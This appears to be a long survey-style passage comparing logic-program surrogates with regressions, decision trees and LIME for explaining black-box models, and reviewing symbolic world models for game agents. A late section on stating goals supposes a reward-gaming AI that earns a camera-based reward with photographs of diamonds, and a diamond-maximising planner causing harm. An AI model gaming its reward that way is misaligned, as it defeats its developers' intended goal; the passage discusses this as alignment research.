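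On balance, the objection holds for claims about what happens inside a model, and no fidelity score can refute it. It is weaker against claims about which features of an input the answers depend on, if the test included inputs with one feature changed at a time. If repainting a red car always changes the train model's answer and lengthening it never does, the answer depends on colour and not on length, whatever the network computes in between. Most of the fidelity scores here come from ordinary collections of texts, where features change together, so they don't support even these weaker claims.

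## Clauses compared with regression coefficients and decision trees

The best surrogates in Gao and colleagues' tests were weighted sums, which matched the classifiers slightly more often than short logical rules did. A regression produces a weighted sum by giving each feature a coefficient, the amount by which it raises or lowers the output. Decision trees are the other common choice. Each form can express some behaviour in one line that another form would need dozens of lines to express, or couldn't express at all with the same features.

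### One car or two

Suppose a regression receives two features of each train: whether it has a red car and whether it has a short car. The least-squares fit to the six trains is

output = −0.75 + 0.75 × (red car) + 0.75 × (short car)

| Train | Red car | Short car | Eastbound | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1, t2, t3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| t4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

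Train t6 has the same inputs as t1, so it gets the same output whatever the coefficients are. A regression usually captures a combination by multiplying two features, but here the product is also 1 for both trains. A decision tree or a neural network would fail on these two columns for the same reason. The true rule distinguishes t1 from t6 because its conditions share the variable C.

A third column, "has a car that is both red and short", repairs the regression completely, but somebody has to think of that column before fitting the model. A program could instead generate every possible column, though their number grows quickly. If a car has five properties with four possible values each, and a column can specify or ignore each property, there are 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 descriptions of a single car. For rules about two cars, there are almost five million pairs of such descriptions. An ILP system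 such as Popper faces the same combinations but can discard many of them without testing them.

Chemists have met this problem with real data, because a molecule, like a train, has parts (atoms) with properties and connections. Imperial College London's *Predicting mutagenicity* describes 230 compounds, 138 labelled as active in causing mutations. Linear regression could fit 188 of them but not the other 42. The ILP system Progol worked from the atoms and bonds alone. According to *Mutagenesis*, it proposed a new structural warning sign for mutagenicity and still produced understandable theories where a statistical model by skilled chemists failed. *From QSAR to deep learning* describes a more recent move towards molecular fingerprints, graphs and deep learning. Fingerprints are long lists of structural features, so using them resembles generating the columns in advance.

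### A boundary that needs a sum

Now suppose a black box answers yes whenever x1 + x2 > 1, where both features lie between 0 and 1. A linear model needs only two equal coefficients and a cut-off. Rules that compare one feature at a time with a threshold have to approximate the diagonal line with a staircase:

```
yes(P) :- x1(P, A), x2(P, B), A >= 0.1, B > 0.9.
yes(P) :- x1(P, A), x2(P, B), A >= 0.2, B > 0.8.
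```

Seven more rules continue the pattern down to `A >= 0.9, B > 0.1`. They divide the square into ten columns, the first of which needs no rule. The staircase they form lies inside the region, so every point they accept is correct. But in each column they miss a triangle 0.1 wide and 0.1 high, with an area of 0.005, so the total error is 5% of the square. Shifting the steps so that the line passes through the middle of each would halve the error. Without that shift, reducing the error to 1% takes 50 columns.

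Prolog itself can do arithmetic, so one clause is enough:

```
yes(P) :- x1(P, A), x2(P, B), A + B > 1.
```

This fix is similar to adding the extra column to the regression. Someone has to include sums in the language bias, and the learner then has to find the right coefficients.

Decision trees can use sums too. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, by Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, describes a program that builds trees that test a weighted sum of features at each branch. Where the true boundary is slanted, these trees are smaller and more accurate than trees with single-feature tests. Murthy and colleagues add that a tree with fewer branches may still contain more information, since each test is more complicated. Good tests are also much harder to find. With n examples and d features, there are n × d ways to split the examples by a single feature, but up to 2ᵈ × C(n, d) ways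 to split them by a weighted sum. For 100 examples and five features, there are 500 single-feature splits and up to about 2.4 billion weighted-sum splits.

### LIME and the difference between "and" and "or"

LIME, which GELPE and GloVE used to find important words, is the usual way to get coefficients for a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

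1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Remove parts at random to make many variants, and record the black box's answer to each.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original input.
4. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of features to these answers.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

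Here f(z) is the black box's output for variant z, g(z) is the linear formula's output, D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ controls how fast the weight π falls with distance.

A list of weighted words can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

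The weights are less informative when features interact. For example, one black box that classifies single-car trains might require the car to be red and short, while another might require it to be red or short.

| Car | "Red and short" | "Red or short" |
|---|---|---|
| red, short | 1 | 1 |
| red, long | 0 | 1 |
| blue, short | 0 | 1 |
| blue, long | 0 | 0 |

If the four variants count equally, the linear fits are:

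- "and": −0.25 + 0.5 × red + 0.5 × short
- "or": 0.25 + 0.5 × red + 0.5 × short

The coefficients are identical, and only the constant differs. LIME's weighting by distance would change their sizes, but each box would still get two equal positive coefficients. A reader who sees only those coefficients can't tell whether a red long car would pass. In Prolog, "and" takes one clause with two conditions, while "or" takes two clauses with one condition each.

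Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the black box is highly non-linear even near the input. They also note that some behaviour can't be expressed in the chosen parts. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", removing patches of the photograph won't reveal why. In a test with classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This result is good evidence that LIME finds the right features, but the test didn't measure whether the weights convey how the features combine.

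LIME's use of random variants is another concern. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

### Coefficients for a language model's medical estimates

A regression can also describe a black box across all its inputs. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were old models by late 2026, in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with 20 risk factors each, asked each model ten times for every patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, and fitted a linear regression to the answers.

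Mostly the same factors raised the estimated risk across the models, but the size of the effect differed. The coefficient for waist-hip ratio was 0.43 for GPT-4, 3.95 for Claude, and slightly negative for Gemini, though Gemini's was not significantly different from zero. Higher uric acid raised the estimated risk for GPT-4 and Claude but, contrary to the medical evidence, lowered it for Gemini.

Han and colleagues also asked the models to estimate kidney function from age, sex, race and blood creatinine. An older medical formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, a practice that doctors have since rejected because it can hide kidney disease. The corresponding factor was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini.

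Regression suits this question well because it gives the size of the bias as one number. A clause could easily express that race matters, but not by how much. A decision tree would have to repeat the adjustment in every branch for age and creatinine. Han and colleagues also made the result more convincing by using imaginary patients and choosing each patient's race independently of the other values. The factor therefore can't come from a link between race and, say, age in the data.

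The regressions for heart disease are less complete, accounting for between 68.3% and 87.6% of the variation in the models' answers. They can also give impossible results. The published coefficients for GPT-4 give a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker with ordinary blood pressure and blood tests a risk of about −5% or −11%, depending on sex. A decision tree can't do this if each of its answers is an average of answers the model gave.

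The language models' kidney estimates also clustered around particular values, while the regressions gave smooth results. Han and colleagues present the smoothness as an advantage, and it may be one for a doctor who wants a usable estimate. But as explanations of the language models, the regressions are incomplete because they leave out the clustering.

### A surrogate written by a language model

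Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave the job of writing the surrogate to GPT-6 Astra. The black boxes were 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They included logistic regressions, tree-based models and neural networks. GPT-6 Astra could only send made-up patients to a model and read its predictions. It then wrote a formula that could contain three kinds of term:

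- an ordinary coefficient for an input
- a hinge, such as a coefficient times max(age − 75, 0), which has no effect up to age 75 and then grows
- a product of two inputs

For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted an analyst's surrogate with 42 terms. They measured errors in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a predicted probability p. On average, GPT-6 Astra's formulas differed from the models by 0.126 and the analyst's surrogate by 0.186. For a patient with a risk near 50%, these errors are about 3.1 and 4.6 percentage points. R² was 0.976 for GPT-6 Astra's formulas and 0.959 for the analyst's surrogate.

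However, GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products. Liu and Yang acknowledge that no clinician could understand such a formula at a glance, and that a shorter one would be less faithful. The analyst's surrogate had only two products, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the language model and how much from the extra length. A longer automatic regression might have done as well.

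The audit also produced short conditional statements. Liu and Yang had planted one flaw in each of 24 models. In some, the log-odds were 1 too low for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over a certain age and having an irregular heartbeat. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, listing it first in 68 of them. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects.

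Of the 1,089 other reported problems that a program could test on the models, 60% failed, usually because the effect was real but smaller than the required size. The program couldn't find 15% of them in the model at all. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the three known kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws without a language model. The script had the advantage of a list of established risk factors, and nobody has shown what either approach would find if the kind of flaw were unexpected.

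The short statements are more useful to a reader than the 128-term formula. Each describes a group of patients and an error, so a program can test it separately on the black box. The long formula is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra had captured the black box's behaviour, but a reader can't easily tell which of its terms to question.

### A trained policy rewritten in Prolog

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares clauses and decision trees on black boxes that choose actions. Each black box is a neural network that learned a task by trial and error. The method, which uses no language model, records the network's preferred action in many situations and then builds clauses in the style of FOIL, an older rule learner. At each step, it looks for a clause with up to three conditions that covers many of the remaining situations and whose action mostly matches the network's.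 The clauses form an ordered list that ends with a default action.

In one task, DoorKey, a player on a grid has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The learned programs contain clauses like these:

```
act(S, A)       :- nav(S, goal, A), !.
act(S, pick_up) :- facing_key(S), !.
act(S, A)       :- nav(S, key, A), !.
```

The sign `!` makes Prolog ignore the later clauses once one has applied. The predicate `nav` finds the next move on a shortest path to an object, and fails if no path exists. So the player heads for the goal if it can, and otherwise deals with the key.

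Garrido-Merchán built all the programs and trees from networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid and then ran them on two other sizes. The comparison used two tree-building methods, CART and VIPER, each given either the same relational features as the Prolog program or the exact coordinates of the player and objects. The table gives average returns over 15 runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. The return is a score that rewards reaching the goal quickly.

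| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog program | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 clauses |
| CART, relational features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER, relational features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

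Garrido-Merchán attributes the transfer to the relational vocabulary rather than to the choice of a logic program over a tree. The table supports this well, because the same tree methods succeeded or failed depending on the features they were given. A test such as "the player is in column 5 or beyond" means something different on a larger grid, while "the player is facing the key" doesn't. The coordinate trees already performed poorly on the original grid, although one caption in the paper describes them as matching the others there.

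Much of the success is due to `nav`, which Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand. A clause that calls `nav` looks simple, but the call runs a search through the whole grid. The network may choose the same moves without searching.

The Prolog program also agreed with the network less often than the relational trees did, in 90.7% of situations on the original grid compared with about 98.7%. Garrido-Merchán argues that fidelity is the wrong measure here, since the program transfers equally well. That is reasonable if the goal is a program that plays the game, but the trees' closer agreement is a reason to prefer them for understanding what the network does.

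### Where the clauses lose

In CartPole, the task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the network receives four numbers that describe their positions and speeds. The clauses could only compare each number with a fixed set of thresholds, as in the staircase example. Averaged over six settings, from coarse to fine thresholds, the program scored 78.5 points lower than CART and 76.2 lower than VIPER, and it lost in all 15 runs.

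With the coarsest thresholds, a program of nine clauses chose the same action as the network in about 90% of situations but scored only about 210, against the network's 489.8. Each wrong push leaves the pole in a slightly worse position, so the errors add up. With the finest thresholds, the program scored 479.6 but needed about 120 clauses.

Garrido-Merchán attributes the losses to the form of the program, because clauses in an ordered list can't share tests as the branches of a tree do. Choosing thresholds the way a tree would didn't close the gap on average. But any decision tree can be rewritten as a logic program with one clause per leaf, so Prolog can express the winning trees. The limit of three conditions per clause and the step-by-step search, neither of which the experiment varied, may therefore account for part of the difference.

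A slanted boundary is much harder to approximate when there are more features. Garrido-Merchán proves that if thresholds divide each of d features into B intervals, the smallest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/B, while the number of cells the boundary crosses grows like B^(d−1). With 12 intervals and eight features, the boundary crosses on the order of 36 million cells. One rule can cover many cells, so far fewer rules may be needed. If the boundary depends on only two of the eight features, a short staircase is still enough. On LunarLander, a landing task with eight features, the finest-grained program had about 300 clauses and scored 155, compared with the network's 221.

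Garrido-Merchán used a language model only in a small follow-up on another key-and-door task, asking Claude to repair three faulty programs and accepting an edit only if an exact calculation showed a higher return. Claude noticed that one condition left the player stuck next to the door without a key. Its four edits all passed and brought the three programs to the best possible return, which a random search had needed between 57 and 98 evaluations per program to reach. However, the check did not test whether the programs agreed with the network. After the random search's edits, the programs matched the network's actions only about 71% of the time, so they explained it poorly even though they played better.

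### Clauses with weights

Some methods combine the two forms by attaching numbers to clauses. In a probabilistic logic program, each number is the chance that the clause leads to its conclusion when its conditions hold:

```
0.8 :: eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, red).
0.5 :: eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), len(C, short).
```

Both clauses apply to t1. If they act independently, t1 is eastbound with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Such a program can describe a black box that gives probabilities or inconsistent answers, and it keeps the shared variables that a regression lacks.

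RuleFit, which Sovrano used to search for planted rules, works more like a regression. Each rule has a coefficient, and the output is the sum of the coefficients of the rules that apply. *Accurate and Interpretable Computational Modeling of Chemical Mutagenicity* describes a RuleFit model of the mutation problem. The model's rules agreed well with known toxicology, and its performance compared favourably with that of other methods.

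With probabilities or weights added, a reader can no longer judge each clause separately. In an ordinary program without negation, a single westbound train with a short red car proves the eastbound rule wrong. If the rule has a probability of 0.8, one such train does not disprove it, and a reader needs many examples to tell whether the probability should be 0.8 or 0.6. With weights, a correct-looking rule may have no effect on the answer because two others cancel it. Changing one coefficient can also make the others wrong, so it is hard to correct the program one clause at a time. Such models can also get very long, as RuleSHAP's did.

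Weights are easier to read when there are only a few exceptions to a simple formula. Singh and colleagues point out that a program can combine conditions with arithmetic, which neither a plain tree nor a plain linear model allows. One of Liu and Yang's flawed models could take this form:

```
log_odds(P, L) :- base(P, B), correction(P, C), L is B + C.

correction(P, -1.0) :- age(P, A), A >= 75, irregular_heartbeat(P), !.
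correction(_, 0.0).
```

Here `base` stands for an ordinary regression, and the first `correction` clause lowers the log-odds by 1 for one group of patients. An auditor can test that clause by comparing predictions for patients aged 74 and 75, with and without an irregular heartbeat. If many corrections overlapped, the auditor would have to test them in combination, and the program would be no easier to check than a long regression.

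## Rules that describe how an environment changes

The clauses about trains, loans and patients and the rules for runway collisions each describe a case at one moment. The "local world models" drawn from textbooks only list which concepts depend on which. In research on games and planning, by contrast, a world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "symbolic world modeling" for writing such a model as a program. An agent (a program that chooses actions) can use the model to test a plan before carrying it out.

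### A locked door

A rule about an action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) uses one kind of rule for facts to add and another for facts to delete.

Here is an invented example in that form. A player has just opened a locked yellow door with a yellow key, and a learner proposes:

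```
add(open(D))   :- try_open(D), beside(D), key(K), carrying(K).
del(locked(D)) :- try_open(D), beside(D), key(K), carrying(K).
```

The action is `try_open(D)`, and the other conditions are the preconditions. If Add and Del are the sets of facts that the two kinds of rule derive from the present state S, then

next state = (S \ Del) ∪ Add

Any fact that no rule adds or deletes stays as it was. This is the inertia assumption, and it saves the learner from writing rules such as "opening a door doesn't change its colour".

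Next, the player tries to open a red door, d2, while carrying a blue key.

| Fact | Before | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `locked(d2)` | true | false | true |
| `open(d2)` | false | true | false |
| `colour(d2, red)` | true | true | true |

The prediction was wrong about two facts. In the earlier success the key and the door had the same colour, so the learner adds that as a precondition:

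```
add(open(D))   :- try_open(D), beside(D), key(K), carrying(K),
                  colour(K, C), colour(D, C).
del(locked(D)) :- try_open(D), beside(D), key(K), carrying(K),
                  colour(K, C), colour(D, C).
```

Both rules need the new conditions. If the learner corrects only the first rule, the model will predict that a blue key unlocks the red door but leaves it closed.

"Blue keys never work" and "red doors never open" would also explain the failure. The player can rule them out by trying a blue key on a blue door and a red key on the red one.

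Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' system learns clauses of this kind without a language model. It builds new clauses from templates when something changes that no rule predicted, and removes the clauses responsible when a predicted change doesn't happen. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where the player must avoid lava. It settled on 43 clauses within 23 steps and reached the goal in its second game, while a standard neural-network learner first succeeded in game 129. But the researchers had supplied the basic predicates and their types, which made the task much easier.

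### WALL-E 2.0

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, use a language model both to predict outcomes and to write the corrections. It predicts only whether an action will succeed or fail. If "craft a table" succeeds, the rest follows: there is one more table and less wood. The system learns in four stages:

1. The agent acts, and the system compares the predicted outcomes with the real ones.
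2. The language model reads recent transitions and writes rules in English, for example that making an item fails if there is no table nearby. The system also records what each item requires and where the agent has seen things.
3. The language model turns this knowledge into Python functions. Each function takes a situation and an action, and returns success or failure along with some advice.
4. A selection algorithm picks the function that corrects the most wrong predictions, then the one that corrects the most of those remaining, and so on up to a limit.

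Before each action, the agent requests a prediction of whether the action will succeed. If a Python rule and the language model give different predictions, the agent uses the rule's. If the predicted result is failure, the agent reads the advice and proposes another action.

The selection formula in stage 4 rewards rules for correcting errors but doesn't penalise them for making correct predictions wrong. The rule "every action fails" would correct every case in which the language model had wrongly predicted success. The paper's measure of coverage also ignores this harm, since it is the share of the language model's errors that the rules correct. Coverage rose from 0% to 92.3%. But the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7 over the same period, so the rules evidently did more good than harm.

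Those figures come from Mars, a game like Minecraft whose designers altered the terrain, the conditions for survival or the steps needed for a task. In some worlds, cows shoot arrows. The reward mostly counts achievements:

| What changed | WALL-E 2.0 | WALL-E 1.0 | IfR | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 10.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 13.8 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
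| Tasks | 6.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 5.5 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and tasks | 5.8 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and tasks | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

IfR also learns rules with a language model but leaves them in English. DreamerV3, a neural network, trained for a million steps in each world, compared with 5,600 for WALL-E 2.0. WALL-E 2.0 did better than the other language-model methods when only one thing changed, but at least one of them beat it every time two things changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules fit specific mechanics and can't capture more complex ones. Results varied a lot between the nine trials, so the small gaps mean little.

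In ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as putting a cooled lettuce on a countertop, WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of 134 tasks. The best earlier methods completed 95%, or about four fewer tasks.

The selection step keeps only Python rules that correct the language model's errors, so the rules don't fully describe either environment. They leave out whatever the language model already predicts correctly, and that knowledge remains in the model in a form nobody can read.

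### Dividing the cases between rules and a network

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, make this division of labour deliberate. Their system, NeSyS, combines a small language model with Python rules that have weights. The language model gives each candidate next state i a probability pᵢ. Each rule j gives it a score eᵢⱼ, normally between −1 and 1, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. NeSyS then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

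pᵢ × exp(γEᵢ), where Eᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of rule j, and γ is 1 plus the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability among the candidates.

Suppose the language model gives a probability of 0.8 that the blue key opens the red door and 0.2 that the door stays shut, and a rule with weight 1 scores "opens" at −1. The gap between the two log probabilities is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the rule's score is multiplied by γ = 1 + 1.39 = 2.39. The value for "opens" falls to 0.8 × exp(−2.39) = 0.07, which is below the 0.2 for "stays shut", so the prediction is "stays shut". If γ were always 1, "opens" would have a value of 0.29 and would still be the prediction, despite the rule. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, fixing γ at 1 cut average accuracy by 10 to 13 points.

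NeSyS groups the language model's errors on a set of development questions, and GPT-5-mini writes a Python function for each group. NeSyS keeps a function as a rule only if it raises accuracy on those questions. The language model then trains on every example that no rule applies to and on a sample of the others, which are picked less often the more rules apply to them. The errors it still makes after training are used to write more rules.

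Zhao and colleagues tested NeSyS with multiple-choice questions about science tasks, a shopping website and a crafting game. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Environment | Language model | Data used | Reduced data, no rules | Reduced data and rules | All data, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Llama 1B | 45% | 61.7 | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen 4B | 45% | 68.5 | 71.0 | 68.3 |
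| WebShop | Llama 1B | 60% | 45.9 | 92.2 | 47.5 |
| WebShop | Qwen 4B | 60% | 46.1 | 92.6 | 47.3 |
| PlanCraft | Llama 1B | 35% | 75.4 | 87.7 | 80.5 |
| PlanCraft | Qwen 4B | 35% | 85.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |

With about half the training data, NeSyS beat language models trained on all the data without rules in five of the six settings. Without rules, the language models did worse in five settings when trained on the reduced data, so the discarded data was useful and the rules had to make up for its loss. The main results don't include a fully trained model with rules, which might have done better still. On WebShop, the rules alone scored about 91%, so the language models contributed very little there.

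Zhao and colleagues report that small language models often ignore rules given as text. A system in the style of WALL-E 2.0 averaged only 49.0% with Llama and 56.5% with Qwen. This system fed the rules' results back as text, whereas in WALL-E 2.0 itself the rules override the prediction.

### Programs at two levels

Theory-based agents learn an explicit, program-like theory of a game and plan with it. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, TheoryCoder, whose theory has two levels. The upper level consists of actions such as "unblock the door", with preconditions and effects written in PDDL, a planning language that uses predicates and variables much as logic does. The lower level is a Python function that predicts what each keystroke does.

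A planner can read the preconditions and effects of the PDDL actions directly, and chain actions so that each one makes the next possible. With the Python function, it has to run the code to see what a keystroke does, so it tries keystrokes until it gets the effects it needs. On one level of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, planning took 0.4 seconds with the PDDL actions and 149.7 seconds without them.

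GPT-4o wrote the Python function and revised it after failures, while people wrote the PDDL actions. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, players push words around to change the rules. When the agent formed the sentence "rock is flag", the function predicted that a rock would remain at position (9, 3), but a flag appeared there. Given the predicted and actual outcomes, GPT-4o added code that turns rocks into flags. A later level took four revisions because GPT-4o first learned that pushing a rock into goop removes the rock, and only later that it removes the goop too.

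On 17 levels of BabyAI, a game with keys and locked doors, TheoryCoder needed two calls to GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, an old reasoning model that planned directly, needed 49 calls and still failed five levels. o1 sometimes blocked a doorway by dropping a key in it, a mistake that one of the hand-written effects helped TheoryCoder avoid. But this extra knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Baba Is You*, o1 failed four of 13 levels even when its prompt included a winning high-level plan and the true rules of the game.

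*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) introduced TheoryCoder-2 a year later. In this version, GPT-4o also writes the PDDL actions. The prompt contains only toy examples, such as "eat" with the precondition "not eaten" and the effect "eaten". In a simple labyrinth game, GPT-4o wrote an action for moving onto an object, and the agent reused it in two other games. These first games were easy, and every system in the comparison solved them.

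*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that high accuracy on random moves doesn't show that a game model written by a language model is good enough to play with. In the locked-door example, a player who moves at random will rarely carry a blue key to a red door, so the rule that any key works would be almost perfect on random moves. But a planner using that rule might fetch the nearest key and get stuck.

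### Theories in English

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole theory in English sentences. A language model, given the theory in its prompt, estimates the probability of each next state. In a separate call, the same model proposes a new theory. The method accepts the proposal if it makes the observed transitions more probable, and occasionally if it makes them slightly less probable, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. Meanwhile, a small neural network explores the game and is rewarded for finding transitions that the theory predicts badly.

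In the test game, water turns a seed into a plant, one plant feeds a small baby animal, and two plants feed a large one. The table shows how often the top three predictions of Phi-3-mini, a small model, included the true next state. "Fine-tuned" means that Levy and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini directly on the observed transitions instead of giving it a theory.

| What grows | No theory | Theory | Fine-tuned | Theory, new wording | Fine-tuned, new wording |
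|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Small animal | 0% | 2% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Large animal | 0% | 29% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Levy and colleagues expected the theories to cope better than fine-tuning with reworded observations, but the theories coped worse. They often contained particular transitions instead of general rules, the same flaw as in the lists of trains. A stronger model might write more general theories.

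Levy and colleagues also say they want theories that improve the language model's predictions rather than theories that are correct. A theory can therefore score well because its wording leads the model towards the right answer, even if a person who took the theory literally would predict something else.

The systems produce rules in different forms:

| System | Form of the rules | Source of the rules |
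|---|---|---|
| Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' | first-order clauses | a search with templates |
| WALL-E 2.0 | Python functions, drafted in English | a language model |
| NeSyS | Python functions with weights | GPT-5-mini |
| TheoryCoder | PDDL actions and a Python function | people (PDDL) and GPT-4o (Python) |
| TheoryCoder-2 | PDDL actions and Python functions | GPT-4o |
| WorldLLM | English sentences | Phi-3-mini |

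Only the first system writes its whole model in first-order logic, and only it works without a language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, lists inspection and exact replay among the advantages of code, but notes that such code usually covers only one environment.

### Stating goals in readable concepts

Some AI safety researchers hope that readable world models could do much more than win games. At present, developers mostly instil goals by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a system may learn to earn the reward in some other way. Suppose a machine should produce diamonds and its reward depends on a camera. Photographs of diamonds might then earn as much as real ones. With a readable world model, a programmer could define the goal over the state of the world instead:

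```
diamonds(N) :- aggregate_all(count, diamond(_), N).
```

This clause counts the diamonds in a state, and a planner would look for actions that lead to states with a high count. Photographs of diamonds wouldn't raise the count, because the model would represent them as photographs. The goal would be precise but not necessarily safe, because a powerful planner that maximised only diamonds could do enormous harm.

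In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes a "standalone" world model that has no planner and isn't part of any agent. People would read it to learn, for example, how to align AI systems or enhance human intelligence. He compares reading it to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. He accepts that learning by searching through symbolic structures has worked badly, so he would allow any learning process whose output is symbolic.

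Ruthenis expects such a model to exist because the shortest description of a large and varied set of data would state each shared pattern only once, and so build complex concepts out of simpler ones. If length is measured in a language like Python, the description would also avoid neural networks, since each of their parameters would make it longer.

The trouble is that the shortest description need not have separate parts. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | P) the length when the program can also use P. For a typical diamond P and actual diamonds I₁, I₂ and so on, leaving aside small overheads,

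K(P, I₁, I₂, …) ≤ K(P) + K(I₁ | P) + K(I₂ | P) + …

A single program that produces everything can share code at least as well as several separate programs, so compression alone is no reason to keep "diamond" as a distinct concept. Limiting the size of each function might force the program to be split into parts. But several small functions could together form an interpreter for another language, and the description of the rest of the world could then be one long, unreadable input to that interpreter. It isn't clear how to prevent this.

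Even a well-divided model might lack the concepts people need. Almost any good model of the physical world would probably include the concept of a diamond, but "defer to the programmers" is a much less natural concept.

In the comments on the agenda, one reader cites a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replies that Wikipedia is complex too, yet people can find and read the part they need. This answers the objection because the theorem constrains a model's total length, not how well it is organised.

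### Knowledge that its owner can't read

Ruthenis's main evidence that a powerful world model can be readable is that people can examine and combine their own concepts, but people can't read much of what they know. Good cyclists usually can't state the rules that keep a bicycle upright, and people can't transfer a skill from one hand to the other by thinking it through. If people could read how their own vision works, learning to paint would be much easier. Native speakers notice grammatical mistakes without knowing which rule the sentence broke.

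Ruthenis anticipates part of this objection in a footnote. He grants that some human knowledge may be accessible only through intuition, but considers human world models "symbolic enough". For his purposes, it would be enough if people could understand an AI's world model as well as they understand their own. A defender could add that the readable part of human knowledge includes all of science and technology.

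Science may be a misleading example, however. Scientists have to explain their results to one another, so they accumulate the knowledge they can put into words. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth trying is often much harder to explain. If the readable part of an AI's knowledge were much weaker than the whole, developers would have a strong reason to use all of it, including the part they couldn't read.

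The objection seems right about vision, which matters for the diamond machine. The games behind most of these results supply the objects and their properties as text or coordinates. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) argue in *OPINE-World* that earlier programs of this kind learn quickly when someone supplies the symbols, but aren't sufficient when the symbols and the goal are unknown and keep changing. In the real world, something, probably a neural network, would have to decide from camera images when `diamond(x)` is true. If the network mistakes a photograph for a diamond, the readable clause will count the photograph.

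## Whether people understand the rules

The case for using logic programs as explanations assumes that people understand them. Cropper and Dumančić argue that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. But someone can read every clause of a program and still be unable to predict what it will do with a new case.

Donald Michie, a machine-learning pioneer, proposed a stricter standard in 1988. He called a system a weak learner if its predictions improve with more data, and a strong learner if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the examples alone.

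Every ILP system is a strong learner, because it outputs clauses. Whether it is ultra-strong has to be tested on people, and the answer may depend on who they are. King notes that different scientists may need different explanations. The usual measure is

effect = average score with the explanation − average score from the examples alone

Both scores come from new cases. If the effect is negative, the explanation did harm.

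### A rule that students could apply but not find

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, ran the first trial that met Michie's standard. The participants, 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog, had to work out which reactions in an invented chemistry were "exothermic". The correct rule had the same structure as "grandparent", but with meaningless names.

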